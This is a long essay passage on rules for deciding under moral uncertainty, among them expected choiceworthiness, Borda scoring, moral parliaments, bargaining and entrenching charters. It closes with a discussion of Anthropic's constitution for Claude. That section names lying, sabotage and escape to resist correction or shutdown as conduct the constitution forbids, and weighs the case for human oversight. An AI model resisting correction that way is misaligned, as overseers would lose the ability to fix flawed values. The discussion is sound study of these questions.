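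The founder also has to be sure of whichever change she makes. If she gives some credence to limiting ratings and some to leaving them unlimited, far more is at stake under the unlimited rule, and Baker points out that the extreme theory may dominate again when she weighs the two rules. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, makes a similar argument against people who ignore risks below, say, one in a trillion. The post argues that if they are unsure whether they may ignore such risks, the view that they may not will dominate. Someone could reply that people should follow the correct rule for decisions, whether or not they are sure of it. Harman gives much the same answer about moral theories, and defenders of expected choiceworthiness reject it in that context.

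One could also accept the result. Baker thinks this would make studying high-stakes theories a top priority and lead philosophers to search comparative religion and mysticism for ever larger infinities.

Before doing any of this, the founder should ask where the 1,000 came from. A theory's ratings are large only by comparison with another theory's, so the number needs the same kind of support as *k*. Sometimes it has that support. For example, a utilitarian who counts future people as much as present ones agrees about everyone alive now with a utilitarian who counts only present people. The first has far more at stake because there may be trillions of future people, and it would be a mistake to shrink that difference because it is inconvenient. But if the fourth theory shares no judgement with the others and its defender has just announced a large number, the founder has no reason to give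 that amplification a credence as high as 0.01 instead of spreading the credence over many smaller amplifications. This check won't rule out every extreme theory, but it removes those that owe their influence to the choice of unit.

### Absolute prohibitions

Some theories forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which rates lying 9.99 points above not lying, and 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids every lie. If the absolutist theory rates lying at minus infinity, then the expected value of lying is also minus infinity, however small his credence in that theory, and maximizing expected value requires him to let the ten people die.

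The rule soon stops working altogether. Suppose the founder gives some credence to a theory that absolutely forbids binding the unborn, and some to a theory that absolutely forbids any charter under which later people could abandon the last wild species. The first theory rules out A and B, and the second rules out C, so all three charters score minus infinity. If some theory also rates one of them at plus infinity, that charter's total is undefined. In some number systems, infinite quantities can be added and compared, but Baker points out that if we used these, the theories with infinite stakes would again determine the choice.

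Assigning a value of minus infinity to prohibited acts misrepresents most prohibitions. Many people think it is absolutely wrong to punish an innocent person. Every criminal court runs some risk of doing so, and even a small chance of an infinite wrong is infinitely bad in expectation. Yet hardly any of these people want to close the courts, so they must be handling risk in some other way.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest rating each option on two levels, with the lower level counting only when options tie on the upper. Absolutism puts lying on the upper level and saving lives on the lower. Utilitarianism has only one level, which Doug could match with either of these. If he matches it with the lower level, the prohibition on lying determines what he should do. If he matches it with the upper level, saving the ten outweighs the lie, by 99 to 1 in their figures. He should therefore lie as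 long as his credence in the upper match is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

They admit that the lower match seems more natural. Doug gets the answer most people want only because a match he finds implausible overrides everything on the level below, which is again fanaticism, but now in favor of saving lives. Their other suggestion avoids this by treating absolutism as only a ranking, which places lying below not lying but doesn't define how much worse it is, so Doug has no number to multiply by his credence.

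## Deciding when moral theories share no scale

The founder is in much the same position as Doug if she can't tell how a point under the welfare theory compares with a point under the nature theory. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without a common scale. Some use only credences and rankings. Others also use the gaps between ratings, but compare them only within a single theory.

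### Following the most credible theory

In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the simplest rule, which is to act on the theory one finds most credible. The founder has a credence of 0.40 in the welfare theory, so under this rule she signs A.

Splitting the welfare theory in two would switch her to B, as before, although both versions rate A highest and A is still the charter most likely to be right. Gustafsson and Torpman answered that two theories count as one only if she is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. A theory that adds up everyone's welfare and one that gives priority to the worst off would soon disagree about how to spend the fund's income, so they count as separate theories. This test makes the rule definite, but under it she should still sign B, which is the verdict that seemed wrong.

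MacAskill pressed the point with the example of someone who is almost certain that the worst off deserve priority but unsure how much. She divides her credence among so many versions of this view that utilitarianism gets more than any one of them, so the rule follows utilitarianism even on a question where all the versions agree against it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that critics who think these versions belong together must have some principle for grouping theories, which the rule could then adopt. That answers the charge of arbitrariness, but the founder would still need someone to supply the principle.

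Gustafsson nevertheless abandons the rule in the same paper, because of a case about moral progress. Suppose the founder finds two theories equally credible and knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 0.6, but not which one. She will then choose between a bold grant, which the newly favoured theory rates at 5 and the other at 1, and a cautious grant, which both rate at 4. The rule tells her to make the bold grant whichever way the argument goes. But if the welfare theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so a plan of always being bold has an expected value of

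0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

A plan of always being cautious is worth 4. The figures are the same if the other theory is true, so by following the rule she does worse according to every theory she takes seriously.

This calculation never compares one theory's points with another's, so a defender of the rule can't dismiss it for making such comparisons. Gustafsson shows that several other rules fail in the same case, including equal ranges, equal variance and the rank-based rule described below. The founder could avoid the loss by committing to the cautious plan in advance, but she would then have to ignore the new argument.

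### Scoring charters by rank

For theories that only rank the options, MacAskill recommends a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, he defines an option's *Borda score* under a theory as the number of options that rank below it. The founder multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds the results.

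| Moral theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.40 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Nature | 0.35 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-government | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

C wins because no theory ranks it last. Suppose a lawyer then drafts two more versions of A that differ only in having slightly higher running costs, so every theory ranks them just below A. With five options, the scores run from 4 to 0. The welfare theory ranks the new versions above C and B, so A now wins with 2.80 to C's 2.45. Adding the two drafts changes the decision even though nobody would sign either of them.

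MacAskill corrects for this by letting near-copies share the weight of one option, as with equal variance. An option's score is then the total weight of the options below it minus the total weight of those above it. If the three versions of A weigh a third each, A scores 0.27, B −0.10 and C 0.50, so C wins again. The subtraction is necessary because A would still beat C, by 1.47 to 1.25, if the founder counted only the weight below each charter.

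She also has to decide how much weight to give each version. A wins if each weighs more than half as much as B or C, and it isn't obvious how different two charters must be before they deserve separate weights. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that there is any natural way to assign the weights without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. He also objects that the rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large, although a ranking alone doesn't show how large the steps are.

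Tarsney prefers to compare options two at a time. C beats A by 0.60 to 0.40, because the nature and self-government theories both rank C higher, and it beats B by 0.65 to 0.35. Adding copies of A doesn't change either result. Roughly, his rule, the *uncovered set*, excludes an option if some rival beats both that option and everything the option beats. This leaves the founder with only C.

Comparing options in pairs doesn't always produce an overall winner. If she had equal credence in three theories that ranked the charters A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by two to one. All three would remain options, and she would need some other way to choose.

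### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that someone uncertain about morality could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. He developed the idea with Toby Ord, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) sets it out in detail. In the founder's parliament, the welfare theory would have 40 delegates, the nature theory 35 and the self-government theory 25. The delegates can negotiate, suggest new options and trade votes before the final ballot.

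Under a simple plurality vote with no negotiation, A would win with 40 votes. Newberry and Ord instead favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. If the delegates fail to agree and each group votes for its favourite charter, the welfare theory's rating of the resulting lottery is

0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.75

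| Moral theory | Lottery | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 5.75 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Nature | 5.0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Self-government | 3.9 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Only C gives all three groups more than the lottery does, so they have reason to vote for it together. The lottery also protects minorities, since even a small group's votes have some chance of deciding the outcome and the other groups gain by winning its support.

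If the delegates don't agree, a real lottery might select an option that almost all of them abhor. Newberry and Ord avoid this by supposing that the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, when in fact the founder takes the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but the founder can stipulate what imaginary delegates believe.

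Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament finds compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose two theories are equally credible, and one option scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while another scores 1 and 10. A compromise that scores 5 on both can never have the highest expected choiceworthiness, whatever the credences and exchange rate. Newberry and Ord think a parliament could choose it, but under their own voting method the alternative is a lottery between the first two options. That lottery is worth 5.5 to each side, so delegates who care only about expected value would reject the compromise. Delegates would accept it only if they disliked risk, or if some other voting rule gave them a worse alternative.

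The choice of procedure therefore matters a good deal, and political theorists disagree about which is best. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government, and that a parliament that votes on two options at a time can produce the same cycle as any other method of pairwise comparison.

### Bargaining from a fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliamentary debate with a formula based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. Each theory has one representative, and all of them must accept the outcome. If they can't agree, they receive a *fallback*. Let *u* be a theory's rating of an option, *d* its rating of the fallback and *p* the founder's credence in it. Among the options that no theory rates below the fallback, she chooses the one with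 the highest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)^*p*₃

With the parliament's lottery as the fallback, A and B drop out. C offers gains of 1.25, 1.0 and 6.1. Lotteries between charters are also options, but C scores higher than any of them.

The formula needs no exchange rate. If she multiplied all the welfare theory's ratings by 1,000, the products for all the options would rise by the same factor and their ranking would stay the same. Listing the welfare theory twice, at 0.20 each, would make no difference either, because the two exponents add up to 0.40.

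The choice of fallback can change the charter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three fallbacks: the lottery, the worst rating that each theory gives to any option, and whatever would happen if the decision-maker did nothing. They find no compelling reason to prefer one of them.

| Fallback | Result |
|---|---|
| Lottery in which each theory picks its favourite | C |
| Each theory's worst rating among A, B and C | C |
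| Her existing will, which sets up charter B | B |
| A gift to a hospital, rated 8 by the welfare theory and 0 by the others | 0.6 chance of A, 0.4 chance of C |

If her existing will sets up B, the nature theory's representative already has a 10, so she refuses every change. If the money would otherwise go to the hospital, the welfare theory's representative refuses C because it is worth only 7 to her, and the others have to offer her a good chance of A.

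Charter D, the terrible proposal that made A win under equal ranges and equal variance, can also make A win under bargaining. If the fallback is each theory's worst rating, D lowers it to −90 for the nature and self-government theories. Any other charter is then such a large gain on both theories that the difference between A and C is small by comparison, and A wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the fallback only from options that no alternative beats on every theory, which excludes D. But they point out that one can calculate the variance from the same options, so bargaining has no real advantage here.

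Its advantage over expected choiceworthiness in avoiding fanaticism is also smaller than it looks. In the earlier example, a theory with a credence of 0.01 rates A at 1,000 and the other charters at 0. The 1,000 no longer matters, since the formula ignores each theory's unit, but the theory's representative can now refuse a deal. The fallback lottery gives A a chance of about 0.41, so she rejects C, and no other mixture of charters satisfies all four representatives. The founder is left with the lottery, in which A is the most likely result. If the fallback is instead each theory's worst rating, she secures only about a 2 per cent chance of A, and C is chosen otherwise. A parliament also avoids the veto, because 99 delegates can agree on C without the hundredth.

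Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say it is an open question which approach is better. The veto is a strong reason to be cautious about any version of bargaining that requires unanimous consent and uses the lottery as its fallback.

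### Trading influence across decisions

A theory's delegates can also concede an issue they consider minor in return for one they consider important. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people nearby. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory, which rate the four combinations as follows.

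| Combination | Utilitarian | Common-sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the theories disagree each time, and under the bargaining approach she tosses a coin. The two tosses have an expected rating of 0 under both theories. If she takes the decisions together, the utilitarian representative can agree to let the two die, losing 1 point, and gain 19 on the donation. The common-sense representative makes the opposite exchange, and each ends with 9.

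This approach is attractive because it lets Jenny respect what matters most under each theory without comparing their units, but the verdict depends on which decisions she considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect, because nobody can plan a whole life at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether decisions are considered together or separately, provided the issues are separable under each theory.

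Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think decisions group naturally, because a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her problems together. The founder can settle the charter and the fund's investment rules in one sitting, but cannot settle a thousand years of grants that way.

That seems a sensible limit, but it leaves trades over time insecure, because a contract can't enforce them as it could a bargain between two people. Suppose the nature theory's representative accepts a dam this year in return for a forest in ten years. If the founder no longer believes the nature theory by then, she must either provide the forest anyway or break the agreement that justified the dam.

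### Dividing the money

If the resource can be divided, the founder could use each theory to direct a share equal to her credence in it. She would commit 40 per cent of the fund to human welfare and 35 per cent to wild nature, and place the remaining 25 per cent under the terms of charter C. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that some large donors seem to work roughly this way, and give the example of Open Philanthropy. It distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and calls its approach "worldview diversification".

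Expected choiceworthiness rarely supports such a split. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that rates each dollar for deworming children five times as highly as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory with the opposite ratings. If she gives *d* per cent of her money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*

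This is highest when *d* is 100, so she should give nothing to the soup kitchens. It would favour a mixture if each additional dollar given to a cause did less good than the last, but not usually in proportion to her credences.

Many people would still prefer to split the money, and bargaining can recommend this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that it does so for the right reason. Their formula ranks a 60–40 split equally with a lottery for all the money with 60 and 40 per cent chances, but few people who want to divide a donation would be equally happy to gamble with it.

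Dividing resources by credence can also produce a result that is worse under every theory than an available alternative. In the founder's table, if the ratings rise in proportion to the money spent, the divided fund scores 5.75, 5.0 and 3.9 under the three theories, the same as the lottery, and C scores higher under all three.

Kaczmarek and colleagues give a starker case, in which Jane now divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If she spends half her savings on a fertility programme and half on contraception, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets would be worth 3 on both.

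They conclude that proportional shares should be only the starting point. In their *moral marketplace*, each theory's representative owns a share of the money and may spend it alone or make contracts with the others. Jane's two representatives agree to buy nets, and the founder's three agree on C. Where no contract would benefit both sides, as with deworming and soup kitchens, the money stays divided. (Harry Lloyd develops a similar idea in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*.)

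The marketplace is less convincing when there is nothing to divide between the theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with a credence of 0.1 that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 0.9 that this would violate his rights. They suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals her credence in it, so there would be a 10 per cent chance that she pushes him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery, which here means leaving him alone. But this has the same effect as following the most credible option whenever the theories' representatives can't agree.

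People with different moral views can also make such bargains, which Ord called *moral trade* in 2015. Suppose one of the fund's trustees cares most about farm animals and a colleague cares most about poverty. The colleague might give up meat if the trustee donates a tenth of her salary to the poor, and both would think this made the world better. They can do this without doubting their own views or agreeing on a scale.

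Real trades raise difficulties that imaginary ones avoid. She has to trust that he isn't eating meat at home, and that he would have eaten it without the agreement. Someone might take up a harmful cause to be paid for dropping it. In the founder's mind, a theory's bargaining power also depends on how credible she finds it, but among real trustees, a rich one with a foolish moral view has more to offer than a poor one with a sensible view.

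### Attempts to use the rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online moral parliament for deciding how to divide money between charitable projects. Users choose from a set of worldviews or build their own by setting, for instance, how much animals and future people count and how much risk is acceptable. They then assign delegates to the worldviews and choose a rule for reaching a decision. The software multiplies each worldview's weights by estimates of what each of 19 hypothetical projects would achieve.

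Rethink Priorities tested the tool on a parliament modelled on the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so utilitarians of various kinds received two-thirds of the seats. The test covered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

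| Rule | What the test parliament funded |
|---|---|
| Most credible theory | Prevention of global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A broad mixture, with surprisingly little for global health |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

The delegates and projects were the same throughout, so the differences came from the rules. In a separate test, with equal seats for all the worldviews, the researchers made the potential benefits ten times larger for a project that raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. With that change, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured the project, but approval voting did not. Rescaling a whole theory does not change the result of Nash bargaining, but improving one option relative to the others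 can.

The test can't show which rule is best. Rethink Priorities chose default values partly because they gave intuitive rankings, so the tool can't provide independent support for those rankings. Rethink Priorities' staff spent many hours disagreeing about the settings. They also warn that the format may not suit theories about what is permissible, since it represents every theory's judgments as amounts of value.

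Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues adapt the software for public policy in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. They want citizens to supply the values and experts to estimate the effects, so that a policy does not depend on a citizen's mistaken belief about a vaccine, for example. They created six hypothetical participants and gave them three problems, including how a local government should spend a grant to fight COVID-19. A participant who prioritises rescuing people in immediate danger rated antiviral drugs for hospitals highest. A libertarian favoured voluntary vaccination outreach and strongly opposed enforcing mask rules. Clatterbuck and colleagues assumed that every project would do an equal amount of good overall, which isolates the moral disagreement but is unrealistic. Because the participants were invented, the exercise shows how the method works but does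 not test whether real citizens would accept its decisions.

Researchers have also tried using voting between moral theories to train AI systems. In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained software agents in simple simulated worlds based on trolley problems. They found that uncertainty between theories could curb the extreme behaviour that came from committing to one, but they had to choose between voting methods with different weaknesses. Other researchers have proposed the Borda rule for AI systems that serve people with conflicting values.

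### The verdicts compared

Most of the rules choose C for the founder, but that is weak evidence in their favour. C is the best charter on one theory and second best on the other two, so almost any rule that considers more than each theory's favourite will choose it. The rules differ more when there is no good compromise, or when someone adds options, divides theories or changes the fallback.

| Rule | What it needs | Verdict | Typical failure |
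|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | Credences and each theory's favourite option | A, or B if the welfare theory is split | Changes with how one divides theories, and ignores how bad a mistake would be |
| Option most likely to be right | Credences and each theory's favourite option | A | Ignores how bad a mistake would be |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Credences and ratings on a common scale | C | Unlikely theories with huge stakes can dominate |
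| Borda rule | Credences and rankings | C | Adding similar options can change the winner |
| Uncovered set | Credences and rankings | C | May leave several options when preferences go in a circle |
| Moral parliament | Credences, each theory's ratings and a voting procedure | C | Changes with the procedure and with which decisions are grouped together |
| Nash bargaining | Credences, each theory's ratings and a fallback | C, with the lottery as fallback | Changes with the fallback, and may give an unlikely theory a veto |
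| Proportional division | Credences and a divisible resource | 40% to welfare, 35% to nature, 25% on C's terms | Every theory may prefer another option |
| Moral marketplace | Credences, each theory's ratings and a share of resources for each | C | Must rely on a lottery or the likeliest option when nothing is divisible and no deal is possible |

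## Deciding now or keeping the choice open

Instead of signing charter C, the founder could sign nothing this year and keep studying the question. Waiting may have *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open in case one learns something before making it. Option value depends on later people choosing better, while the self-government theory gives her a reason to wait even if they choose badly.

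### When waiting pays

Suppose the founder has narrowed the question to two goals, one of which is right, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the first. Serving the right goal is worth 100 and serving the wrong one is worth 0, so committing the fund to the first goal now has an expected value of 60. If she waits, the fund loses a tenth of what it could have achieved, and the people who choose later will pick the right goal with probability *r*. Waiting has an expected value of 90*r*, which exceeds 60 when *r* is above about 0.67.

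If she thinks moral opinion only drifts, later people are as likely to pick one goal as the other. Waiting is then worth 45, and she should choose now.

Someone might also take the decision away from her. If *r* is 0.9, waiting is worth 81. But if there is a chance *q* that a government or an heir will seize the fund in the meantime and impose a worthless goal, the value of waiting falls to 81(1 − *q*), which is less than 60 once *q* exceeds about 0.26. Over a ten-year wait, a risk of only about 3 per cent a year is enough to reach that threshold.

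Instead of leaving the money idle, she could use it to serve the first goal provisionally and let later people choose again. This has a 0.60 chance of saving the tenth that waiting would lose. If nobody seizes the fund, this option is worth 6 + 81 = 87, more than either committing or waiting. But staff and beneficiaries grow attached to what a fund already does, and if that attachment lowered *r* below about 0.83, leaving the money idle would be better.

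The calculation also leaves out who is harmed by the delay. If legislators in 1861 had put off a decision on slavery to think more about it, four million people would have remained enslaved in the meantime. A 10 per cent loss that might be acceptable if spread over everyone may be unacceptable if it falls on people who are already being wronged.

### What moral inquiry is worth

MacAskill and colleagues calculate what a foundation should pay for better moral beliefs. Its leader has $10 million, which could provide 100,000 years of healthy life by preventing malaria or keep 380 million hens out of cages for a year. She is 99 per cent sure that the hens' conditions don't matter, and 1 per cent sure that sparing one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If the second view is right, the hen campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy human years. But its expected value on her present credences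 is only 38,000, so she funds malaria prevention.

She could first investigate what the philosophical arguments favour. The table shows the most she should pay to find out.

| How often the arguments favour the truth | Her credence that hens matter if the arguments favour them | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 0.083 | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 0.029 | $0.3 million |
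| 70% | 0.023 | Nothing |

In the bottom row, the hen campaign would still be worth less than malaria prevention even if the arguments favoured the hens. She has no reason to pay for an answer, because none would change her decision. Delaying a choice likewise has no option value if nothing people might learn would change it.

It is hard to know which row applies. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often study has changed one's moral views in the past. They grant Christian Tarsney's point that people who keep changing their minds may have been overconfident each time, but they think people are also too slow to give up views that are convenient or popular.

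### Preparing for a wrong nobody has identified

Williams argues that some grave wrong is probably under way, and asks what a society should do before it knows which one. The natural answer is to hedge against each possibility. A driver who is unsure whether she has enough fuel can fill the tank, and a person who is unsure whether animals matter morally can stop eating them.

Williams thinks that taking precautions against possible wrongs fails for a whole society, partly because the society could be erring in either direction. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or too few to protect oppressed people from tyrants, and no number of wars is certain to avoid wrongdoing. Precautions also compete for money, since what a government spends on conserving forests it can't spend on feeding the hungry. And a society can't take specific precautions against a wrong that nobody has thought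 of.

Even giving up meat is a less certain hedge than it looks. MacAskill and colleagues point out that buying beef causes farmers to raise more cattle, and if those cattle have good lives, a total utilitarian may count this as a benefit. Vegetarians may also forgo other ways of doing good. If a strict vegetarian diet costs an extra $1.53 a week, the extra spending over forty years would be enough to save a human life. MacAskill and colleagues still think the case against eating factory-farmed chicken is roughly right, but it depends on assumptions about which animals have lives worth living.

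A society could try to do as little as possible. Williams objects that such a society would neglect any duties it has to help others, and that its children would be as ignorant as their parents.

Williams proposes preparing to recognise and stop any moral catastrophe. Recognition takes more than philosophy. Suppose it is wrong to kill self-aware beings needlessly. Nobody will apply this to dolphins until biologists discover that dolphins are self-aware, engineers design nets that spare them, and somebody puts these findings together and persuades the fishermen or a legislature. He therefore wants faster progress in every field that bears on what people can do and what their actions involve, and a public that is better at telling good ideas from bad.

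Stopping a wrong costs money. If Americans decided to give up animal farming, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs, and farmers would have to change their crops. Williams wants governments to save for moral emergencies the way they stockpile for military ones, and to avoid large debts. He also wants them to build things that are easy to alter. Many American towns are laid out so that nobody can live there without a car. A country that found a moral reason to abolish private cars would have to rebuild those towns almost completely.

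### Sacrifices on the scale of a war

Williams goes further and argues that, since it was worth fighting wars to end slavery and stop the Holocaust, ending an unrecognised wrong of similar size warrants "substantial, war-scale sacrifice". He lists measures to consider if there were reason to think they would hasten progress: accepting lower living standards and less privacy, concentrating schooling on the most talented children, and having doctors focus on keeping people productive rather than on prolonging the lives or easing the suffering of the old and dying.

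The soldiers who fought those wars knew what they were trying to stop, whereas a programme of general progress is much less directly connected to its goal. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of an unrecognised wrong with a million victims a year, and a 0.2 chance that such a programme would end it five years sooner. The programme would then spare 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 million, or 500,000 people, in expectation. The American Civil War killed roughly 700,000, so these figures would not quite justify a loss of life on that scale. With a 0.02 chance of success, the programme would spare only 50,000. More hopeful figures would support Williams, but he leaves it to sociologists to work out what speeds up moral progress.

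Much cheaper measures have not been tried. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05 per cent of its income directly on working out what we ought to do. Doubling that would cost at most about $64 billion a year, far less than a major war.

Some of Williams's measures could also make wrongs harder to find. A government that knows more about its citizens can silence critics more easily, and schools that favour a gifted few may leave out people who know about a wrong because they suffer it. Giving less care to the old and dying would worsen their treatment when, as Appiah suspected, old people are already treated badly. Williams admits that later people may need to reverse extreme measures, but thinks the risk may be worth taking. His argument is convincing for research, savings and adaptable institutions, which would be useful even if no catastrophe were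 under way. It is much weaker for measures that would be serious wrongs if he were mistaken about their benefits.

### Rules that lapse and rules that bind

Williams wants legislatures to make their policies easy to change. He criticises the Congress that passed the Eighteenth Amendment for writing a ban on alcohol into the Constitution when it could have sought a power to regulate alcohol instead. A later majority would know more about Prohibition from having lived under it, but would still need a supermajority to end it. He recommends sunset clauses, which let people with experience of a policy decide whether to keep it.

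| Device | What later people must do to change the rule | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Nothing, since the rule lapses unless they renew it | A good rule lapses through neglect or obstruction |
| Amendment threshold | Win a supermajority | A minority keeps a bad rule in force |
| Unamendable clause | Replace the constitution or break it | People can't remove a bad rule without overturning the legal order |
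| Court power to revise a charitable trust | Persuade a court that the original purpose has failed | The judges' own moral views influence the new purpose |

The case for binding later majorities is that they can be wrong too. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority, but this requirement did not protect the constitution, since the act got that majority after the government had arrested opposition deputies or driven them into hiding.

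The parliaments of more than two thirds of the West German states ratified the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of it. Under Article 79(3), however, no majority may remove the principle of human dignity, the democratic order or the division of the country into states.

A rough calculation shows when binding later people makes sense. Suppose a drafter has credence *p* that her rule is right. Let *a* be the chance that a later majority would try to repeal it if it is right, and *b* the chance that they would try if it is wrong. If losing a right rule is as bad as keeping a wrong one, entrenching the rule does more good than harm when

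*pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*

If she has a credence of 0.60 that the rule is right, she should entrench it only if she has so little faith in later people's judgment that she thinks they are more than two thirds as likely to attack a right rule as a wrong one. With a credence of 0.98, that ratio need only exceed about one fiftieth. But she may be overconfident, and if her credence should be 0.70, the ratio must exceed three sevenths.

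The Corwin Amendment was also meant to put a rule beyond the reach of later majorities, so permanence alone can't be what was wrong with it. Article 79(3) mostly protects the conditions under which people can discover and correct mistakes, including the standing of those whom a majority might want to exclude, while the Corwin Amendment would have protected their exclusion. Article 79(3) also protects Germany's division into states, which a democracy doesn't seem to need in order to correct its mistakes. Article 146 provides for a new constitution freely adopted by the German people, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 79(3) would limit it.

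Drafters can protect a clause from amendment and also set a date when that protection ends. The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V ruled out any amendment of that clause until the same year. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. The protection was temporary, but traders brought in tens of thousands of enslaved people while it lasted.

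Private founders can bind later people for even longer, because a charitable trust can last indefinitely. Under a doctrine called *cy-près* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a court may redirect a trust's money to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impracticable. Since 1960, English legislation has also allowed this when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. The Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson left money in 1861 to create a public sentiment that would end slavery. By the time the Massachusetts courts settled the case in 1867, slavery was over, so they redirected the money to helping freed people.

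Jackson had also left money to campaign for women's rights, including the vote. The same court refused to treat that as a charity, because its aim was to change the law. A founder who relies on later judges depends on their morals as well as their skill in finding the nearest purpose. Charter C avoids this by letting each generation amend the terms directly, but it doesn't protect against a generation that misuses that power.

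### Setting the values of an AI system

AI developers have begun to write down the values they want their systems to have. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, published the text it uses in training to shape the model's character. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, expect that parts of their thinking will look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". (Carlsmith is the philosopher who imagined grateful descendants looking back, and Karnofsky also contributed.)

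They leave the choice of moral theory open. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, they hope the model will act well by its standards. If there isn't, they hope it will follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways their followers endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, it should follow the ideals in the text, such as honesty and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

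For now, they rank not undermining human oversight above ethics in general. The model may object to an instruction and may refuse to take part in something abhorrent, but it must not lie, sabotage its work or escape to prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down. They argue that little is lost if a model with good values accepts correction, whereas terrible harm could follow if a model with bad values can't be corrected.

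Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a model's values are good, unnecessary deference does 1 unit of harm, and bad values do 100 units if nobody corrects them. The expected harm is then 0.9 units from accepting correction and 10 from resisting it. Even at a 0.98 chance, the figures are about 1 and 2. But this calculation assumes that the overseers would notice bad values and replace them with better ones. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always submitted would be only as good as the people controlling it. They also include a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with a biological weapons attack. These work like unamendable clauses for the model, though the company can still rewrite them.

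Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* calls the constitution a living document and says the company expects to make mistakes. Revising the text may be easier than undoing its effects. Claude models use it to produce training data and to rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train later models on the results, so a moral error in the text could pass from one model to the next. The company also asks Claude models for comments on the constitution. Their approval is weak evidence that it is sound, because they were trained on it, and their criticism would be more informative.

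The power to revise also belongs to very few people. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, AI constitutions lack the broad consent that a democratic process can signal, and no independent body decides disputes over what they mean. Outsiders can read Anthropic's constitution and object to it, but they cannot amend it.

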